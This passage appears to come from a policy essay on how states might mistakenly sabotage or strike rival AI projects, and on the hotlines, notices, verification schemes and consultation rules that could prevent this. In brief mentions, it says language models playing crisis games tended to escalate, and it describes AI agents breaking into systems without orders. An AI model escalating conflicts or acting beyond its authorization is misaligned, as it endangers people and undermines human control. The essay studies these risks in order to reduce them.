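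Players' fear about their own vulnerability gave them no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Access to the enemy's system was more dangerous, because overconfidence in that access encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. Such a campaign could provoke nuclear use that neither side had planned.

Vulnerability also encouraged some groups to let lower-ranking commanders launch weapons on their own authority, or to automate part of the launch process, so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by cutting communications. These measures make the threat of retaliation more credible, but they also make an accidental launch more likely. A government that feared for its datacenters might similarly authorize its cyber command to retaliate immediately, leaving no time to discover that the cause was a faulty chip.

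The game's strengths are that it separated access from vulnerability and had enough players to compare groups. Its main weakness as a guide to AI sabotage is that it was about nuclear weapons. Losing control of them could leave a state defenseless within minutes, while losing a datacenter would usually be less urgent. Players also knew their mistakes would kill nobody, which might have made them bolder.

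### Why the findings seem to conflict

The surveys suggest that cyberattacks are relatively safe, but *Hacking Nuclear Stability* suggests that having the means to carry them out can make a crisis worse. These findings are compatible because survey respondents were deciding how to react to an attack on their own country, while players with secret access were deciding how to use an advantage before they lost it.

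The firebreak could even encourage sabotage, because a state that expects its victim to show restraint has less reason to fear retaliation. In an invented example, the yearly chance of sabotage is 4 percent and the victim has a 50 percent chance of responding with military force, so the yearly chance of a military response is 2 percent. If the firebreak cuts the victim's chance of responding this way to 10 percent but makes sabotage five times as likely, the yearly chance of a military response is still 2 percent. Researchers who studied only the victim's reaction would miss the increase in sabotage and wrongly conclude that the firebreak had cut this risk by four-fifths.

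Whether the firebreak protects AI projects also depends on what leaders think they would lose. If they regard a datacenter as a commercial asset, they may respond with the restraint that survey respondents showed. If they think it is their only defense against a rival's superintelligence, they may treat its loss more like the loss of nuclear command. The same sabotage could therefore lead to restraint or to military retaliation, and an attacker who misjudged the victim's beliefs could start a war with a cyberattack.

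### Games played by AI models

Games with people are expensive to repeat, so some researchers now use language models as players. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play eight nations at once and found that all the models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes unpredictably. Panda and Reddie note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that experiments placing models in nuclear crises have led to alarming headlines.

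League and Dawson reported a calmer result in War on the Rocks in September 2026. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border. The AI players made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In a second game, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. Players set their own agendas in both games, but in a third, Red had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. Such a goal can itself make a player aggressive, so differences in instructions may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

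Researchers can run crisis games with AI players hundreds of times, which makes the games useful for learning which features of a crisis matter. They are weaker evidence of what human leaders would do, although they may become more relevant if governments use AI advisers in a crisis.

### A game with several states and separate warnings

None of these studies varied the number of states that could attack based on their own imperfect warnings, but a simple experiment could. One team would run an AI project, and a random draw would make it dangerous one time in five. Each of the other teams would get a private alarm that sounds for 80 percent of dangerous projects and 20 percent of harmless ones. A single alarm would then mean a 50 percent chance that the project is dangerous. The organizers could set the payoffs so that attacking is worthwhile when that chance is above 40 percent. A team on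 its own would then have good reason to act on its alarm.

If every team acted on its own alarm, a harmless project would be attacked 20 percent of the time with one team, 49 percent with three and 67 percent with five. A dangerous project would be missed 20 percent of the time with one team and less than 1 percent with three. If teams tended to hold back and leave the attack to others, adding teams would increase mistaken attacks by less, and more of the dangerous projects would succeed. In some games, all the teams should receive the same alarm. Adding teams should then have much less effect on mistaken attacks, unless the extra teams differ in how cautious they are.

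To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 49 percent, this experiment would need about 40 groups with one watcher and 40 with three, all facing harmless projects. That is about 240 people, fewer than half as many as played in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Studying how teams respond to dangerous projects would take more groups. Rare errors would be much harder to measure, because detecting a rise from 1 to 3 percent would take more than 750 groups of each kind, which is practical only with AI players.

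The organizers could then extend the game to cover what happens after an attack. The project's datacenter would sometimes fail by chance, and its owner would see only partial evidence of whether a fault or a rival caused the failure, and of which rival it was. Counting how often owners retaliated against an innocent team would measure a danger that the surveys left out. Some versions could offer only cyber sabotage and others only physical attacks that do the same damage, to test whether the firebreak holds when owners are unsure who attacked. Others could give a team secret access to the datacenter that it might lose by waiting.

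The length of a game also affects the risk of a mistaken attack. Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that much of the danger comes from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, and that faster development could therefore make the world more stable. If each round carried a 5 percent chance of a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one would be 46 percent over 12 rounds and 19 percent over four. But faster development also leaves less time to check each warning. If hurried teams launched mistaken attacks in more than about 14 percent of rounds, the shorter game would be more dangerous. Organizers could run both versions and compare the results.

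People who volunteer for a crisis game expect a crisis, which could make them too ready to believe an alarm. Long uneventful stretches would help, since most real-world warnings are false, but they would also make the game duller and harder to recruit senior people for. The scenario exercise that Stokes recommended to the US government might attract some senior people. Its organizers would learn more if several teams played it separately and some of those teams watched a harmless project.

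## Measures to prevent attacks based on error

A mistaken attack on AI compute usually needs several failures in a row. Officials misread a rival's project or the cause of a breakdown, nobody corrects them, and their leaders decide that an attack is worthwhile. Governments can try to prevent any of these failures, and Cold War agreements offer some evidence of what works.

### Hotlines and launch notices

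In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline for typed messages between their capitals. A hotline helps most when one side has seen something alarming and does not know what it means. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft flying toward the area were going to help the ship. Moscow might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

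The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to warn each other in specific situations, which a hotline alone does not oblige states to do. In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war. They also promised to report worrying signs of interference with their warning systems, and to announce in advance any missile launch that would cross their borders in the other's direction. A 1988 agreement extended the duty to announce launches to every test of a long-range ballistic missile, with at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area.

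Launch notices prevent false alarms by explaining a harmless event before anyone detects it. They reveal little, because the other side's satellites would see the launch anyway. That may be why the 1988 agreement has lasted. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep sending launch notices. A notice can still fail if it does not reach the people watching the screens, as apparently happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

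In June 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to a more ambitious plan, a center in Moscow where American and Russian officers would sit together and share data from their warning systems. Officers from the two countries had already done this in Colorado for a few weeks around New Year 2000, in case date errors in computers caused false warnings. The permanent center never opened, because the governments argued over taxes and legal liability and then their relations worsened. A joint center is harder to achieve than a notice because it needs years of cooperation rather than one message from one side.

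The United States and China have a military crisis line, but it has a poor record. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. That delay would make the line useless during a missile alarm, but it would matter much less if Washington wanted to ask about a training run lasting months.

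### What an AI notice could announce

| Event | What the notice would say | Error it could prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | When it will start and roughly how much computing it will use | A rival mistakes ordinary work for a breakout | A state hides a dangerous project or describes it as harmless |
| Major outage | That a datacenter has failed and its owner suspects a fault | A rival expects blame and prepares for retaliation | The notice reveals a weakness, or tells a saboteur that an attack worked |
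| Escaped agent | That an AI system broke in somewhere without orders | The victim mistakes an accident for an attack by a state | The developer notices too late, or the victim does not believe the notice |

The earlier example of 1,000 projects shows how much announcing training runs could help. Twenty projects are real threats, and the sensor gives an alarm for 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, so without announcements 27 percent of alarms are correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers announce 90 percent of harmless projects but only 10 percent of dangerous ones. Alarms would then be correct 4 percent of the time for announced projects and 77 percent of the time for unannounced ones.

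A state with a 10 percent action threshold would attack only the unannounced projects that set off an alarm. Its mistaken attacks would fall from 49 to about 5, while the real threats it missed would rise from 2 to about 4. But all of the remaining mistaken attacks would hit developers who had failed to announce harmless work, so a clerical error could lead to an attack. If developers announced dangerous projects as often as harmless ones, the announcements would not help the state tell them apart.

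Notices about escaped AI agents would help the victim attribute an incident. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. According to AsiaOne, he worries that one country's automated defenses might respond to suspicious activity and the other country might mistake the response for an attack.

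The victim would have to decide whether to believe such a message, since a deliberate attacker might also claim to have had an accident. To use invented figures, suppose investigators think there is a 50 percent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. If the other government would claim an accident after 90 percent of real accidents and 45 percent of deliberate attacks, the claim lowers that chance only to 33 percent. A message that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more convincing, because an attacker would rarely give itself away. If only 5 percent of attackers would do so, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to about 5 percent. Telling the victim quickly therefore makes the message more credible, as well as helping to limit the damage.

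In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) examines whether an AI channel could be modeled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The centers exchange short, formatted messages at any hour. Al-Sayed thinks that working out such formats for AI would force governments to settle practical questions they have neglected. But the nuclear messages come from governments that control the weapons, whereas private companies hold most of the information about advanced AI, and governments can't announce what they don't know. American companies share their models with the government only voluntarily, and some hacking incidents became public only because the companies reported them.

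The Medicare breach supports this objection. OpenAI recorded the incident at least four weeks before it told the Australian government, and until then even a perfect hotline between governments would have carried no warning. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a British bill that would require operators of essential services, including datacenters, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The bill would make victims report promptly, but an international channel also needs prompt reports from the companies whose agents cause the incidents.

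Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could make communication channels between states less useful. A state that has secretly sabotaged a datacenter will probably deny it, and so will an innocent state, so a denial does little to help the victim identify the saboteur. If other states later discover the lie, they will also trust the saboteur's honest messages less.

### Targets that states agree not to attack

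On December 31, 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Neither may damage the other's reactors, enrichment plants or similar sites, directly or indirectly, or encourage anyone else to do so. Every January 1 since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists giving the location of each site. The exchanges have continued through several crises and the fighting of May 2025.

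The promise not to attack listed sites removes one option that an alarmed leader might otherwise choose. It may also reduce the fear of being struck first. Neither country has attacked a site on the other's list, but this is weak evidence that the agreement restrained them, because both have had nuclear weapons for most of the time it has been in force, and bombing a reactor could spread radioactive material across the region. Inspectors do not check the lists, and each government reportedly believed that the other's first list left out an enrichment plant.

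Several proposals would protect certain targets from AI-enabled attacks. Jiang wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a ban on autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command networks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only a human should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on such networks or on strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. A full ban on attacking energy systems would conflict with MAIM, whose escalation ladder includes attacks on the power plants that supply datacenters.

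*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a narrower protection, in which states would coordinate to spare datacenters that only run services for consumers. This is harder than protecting reactors because there are far more datacenters, and a company can switch chips from serving customers to research without changing the building. A state could hide a breakout in a protected datacenter, and a rival that suspected this would not spare the datacenter unless it could check what the chips were doing.

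### Records of chip use and the cost of checking them

Verification helps a state interpret what it sees in a rival's datacenters and depend less on spies and satellite images. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a demanding example in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. Each country's laws require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A joint secretariat receives a narrow selection of these records and compares them with chip inventories. If the numbers do not match, it asks to inspect the site. The two governments decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be.

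Chips might eventually produce some of the evidence themselves, using cryptography to prove how much computation they have done without revealing details of the training.

This agreement would only give warning, without limiting what either country could build. Daley considers this a weaker bargain but a useful one, and expects it to appeal to states that doubt a temporary lead would last. If a lead could be decisive, the leader would have little reason to take part, because giving warning would reduce its advantage. Verification is therefore hardest to agree on in the situation that MAIM assumes.

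Politics can influence even technical questions, as it did in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that neither number came from a scientist. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it feared. If each inspection had, say, a 10 percent chance of exposing a violation, three would expose at least one 27 percent of the time and seven would do so 52 percent of the time. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

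Daley's main argument is that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse:

- A state needs access to a rival's records or buildings to be sure that it is complying, but the same access can reveal secrets and weaknesses.
- If the rival protects its secrets by releasing less, some doubt remains.
- Better AI tools find more violations in the same records, but they also extract more secrets from them, so the rival has reason to release even less.
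- Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to whatever doubt is left and demand more intrusive checks.

The risk that inspections reveal sensitive information is particularly serious when states threaten sabotage. Under an ordinary arms agreement, an inspector might learn something useful for a future war. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a rival could use a record of which datacenter is running the largest project to choose which one to disable. A developer that might otherwise accept inspections could reasonably refuse them under this threat.

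A small gap in the accounting can also hide a large project. If a secretariat could account for only 95 percent of the work done by a million chips, the other 5 percent would equal the full-time work of 50,000 chips, about as many advanced GPUs as SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek could use in early 2025. Records of training runs might not cover the automated research in an intelligence recursion.

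*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI inspectors could ease the conflict between secrecy and assurance. An AI system would examine code and commands inside a datacenter and report only whether the developer was complying. Unlike a human inspector, it would not leave with what it had learned. The paper acknowledges that this is speculative. Both governments would have to trust the same inspector, and a rival that received only a one-word verdict could not check the reasoning behind it. Officials who doubted the verdict would again ask for the underlying records.

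Imperfect verification could still be worth having. *Against racing to AGI* gives illustrative payoffs for two states deciding whether to race. Each gets 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Inspections might provide that much confidence even if they couldn't provide certainty. The paper adds that states would also need strong penalties for cheating, such as severe economic sanctions, and finds few concrete proposals for them. An agreed penalty would at least give a worried state an alternative to sabotage.

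### Should states harden their datacenters?

The MAIM proposal warns against hardening datacenters, partly for practical reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building a large datacenter deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. The owner would struggle to add many more chips later, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

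The proposal also warns that even rumors of fortification could convince rivals that a state was preparing a bid for dominance. It therefore recommends formal understandings not to fortify, modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited the superpowers' missile defenses. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. Satellites could see the large radars that missile defense required, but states could verify only part of a similar promise about AI, because satellites could see a government digging a vast underground datacenter but not improving its cybersecurity.

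Frelinger and Mueller recommend nearly the opposite in their "AGI Rideout" strategy, published by RAND in April 2026. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient so that rivals gain less by attacking it. They also want it to prepare defenses against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it. It draws on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable during the Cold War, when "riding out" an attack meant absorbing it before deciding how to respond.

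Resilience could prevent both mistaken first attacks and mistaken retaliation. A rival that expects sabotage to achieve little needs stronger evidence before it attacks. A victim that can restore its work from copies elsewhere has less reason to retaliate before it knows what happened.

Mazarr makes resilience the center of a broader plan, "Resilient Equilibrium". Under this plan, the United States would write the mutual promise not to preempt into formal doctrine, improve its intelligence on foreign AI, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to work on their own, but thinks they could be a starting point for other measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

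Under his plan, states would learn more about each other's AI while hiding and dispersing their own infrastructure. These aims are in tension because hidden datacenters are harder to attack but also harder to recognize as harmless. Spare capacity, backup power and stored copies of models would provide resilience without this problem.

Hardening could also push a rival toward more violent methods. *Against racing to AGI* argues that projects may become very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, partly because AI systems could find and fix their own security flaws. MAIM would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. In the paper's example, a state wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular datacenter, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. The state fires missiles at the datacenter and risks a nuclear war.

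Whether hardening has this effect depends on how large the drawbacks of a missile strike would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 units from a rival's breakout, and that after an alarm its officials put the chance of a real threat at 27 percent. Covert sabotage would prevent 60 percent of the loss and has drawbacks of 2 units, including the risk of retaliation, so its average gain is 0.27 × 60 − 2 = 14.2. A missile strike would prevent the whole loss but has drawbacks of 15, for an average gain of 12, so officials prefer sabotage. If better security means that sabotage would prevent only 5 percent of the loss, sabotage is no longer worthwhile and officials choose the missiles, so a false alarm leads to a bombing instead of sabotage. But if a strike has drawbacks of 30, because the rival has nuclear weapons, the same security measures prevent any attack.

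The second case seems closer to that of the United States and China. Mazarr already doubts that either could carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons, and dispersing datacenters would make those strikes even harder. The first case is more plausible for a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Even nuclear powers might face a dangerous period while the work was under way, if rivals rushed to use covert access before they lost it.

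### Rules for the state that wants to attack

A government can adopt some safeguards without its rival's agreement. It could require a second, independent source before any attack, which prevented about 47 of 49 mistaken attacks in the earlier example. The two reports could not rely on the same source or AI model. The rule could fail when leaders are most anxious, because officials under pressure to confirm a report may accept a source they would normally reject.

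A compulsory delay gives governments time to discover mistakes before they attack. In the same example, waiting for a second alarm was worthwhile only if the chance that a real breakout would finish first was below about 21 percent. If a real breakout had a 1 percent chance of finishing each day, a government could wait about 23 days. A delay of a week would be well within that limit, but a month would be slightly too long. Nobody knows the true daily chance, so leaders who believed a breakout was close would be tempted to waive the rule.

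Governments could also try reversible steps first, such as questioning the rival privately, publishing their suspicions or restricting chip sales, and use sabotage only if these failed. *Superintelligence Strategy* applies a similar idea within its escalation ladder by preferring cyberattacks to missiles. But cyberattacks are only partly reversible, because the attacker can stop but can't make the victim forget the intrusion. Even a private question may reveal what the questioner knows and how it found out.

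Consultation among states, which is one way to follow the principle of conformity, would address the unilateralist's curse because one mistaken government could no longer decide alone to attack. States could also build a requirement for joint decisions into the technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions "joint off-switches", which would allow several states to disable an AI project together. Requiring several governments' consent to use the switch would make a mistaken shutdown less likely, but the state that owned the project would have to let rivals install it.

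A promise to consult is easy to break. In June 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to begin urgent consultations whenever they seemed to be at risk of nuclear war with each other. Four months later, during another Arab-Israeli war, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might send troops to the region. American officials put their nuclear forces on higher alert before they replied.

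A state that suspects an AI breakout would have further reasons not to consult the suspect first. Consulting might expose its spies, and the suspect could learn of the planned attack and move its project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a real breakout has a value of 100 units and that any attack has a downside of 20. A surprise attack works 80 percent of the time. Consulting would reveal for certain whether the threat was real, but the warning would reduce the chance of success to 50 percent. If p is the probability that the threat is real, attacking without consulting yields 80p − 20 on average. Consulting, and attacking only if the threat is real, yields p × (50 − 20) = 30p. The state therefore does better to break a promise to consult if p is above 40 percent.

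The promise would therefore restrain governments that are unsure of a threat but not those that feel confident. Confident governments most need restraint, because national security officials tend to be overconfident and the government that is most sure of a threat may have made the largest error. In this example, a penalty of 30 units for attacking without consultation would be enough to restrain even a state that was completely certain. Such a penalty would be hard to impose on a nuclear power, and impossible if nobody could prove who had carried out the sabotage.

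### What Washington, Beijing and London have agreed or proposed

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade talks just before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, from September 23 to 25, 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. The channel built on an earlier plan by the two countries for AI alerts. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Xi and Trump also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries.

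The announcements left out most of the details that would make the channel useful. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, refers only to "AI-related incidents". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the channel would let each government alert the other directly to a serious incident, and that the talks would include methods for testing AI. But on November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a technical failure could still look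 like an attack unless the two governments agreed on these points.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent counted this among the trip's main achievements. The agreement extends the principle, endorsed by Xi and President Joe Biden in November 2024, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

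The new agreement could stop an automated system from starting a conflict. It would do less about a person who trusts a false report, as the analyst in the Chinese ship case did. It also might not cover covert sabotage of a datacenter, depending on what counts as a "major" action. Jiang had asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words for different practices.

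On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would try to negotiate as president of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and bad actors should not get hold of it.

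Prompt reports and independent checks could reduce both missed warnings and false alarms about AI projects. The compact would give a worried state better evidence, but none of its four aims would restrict sabotage.

Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. That may be difficult. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again.
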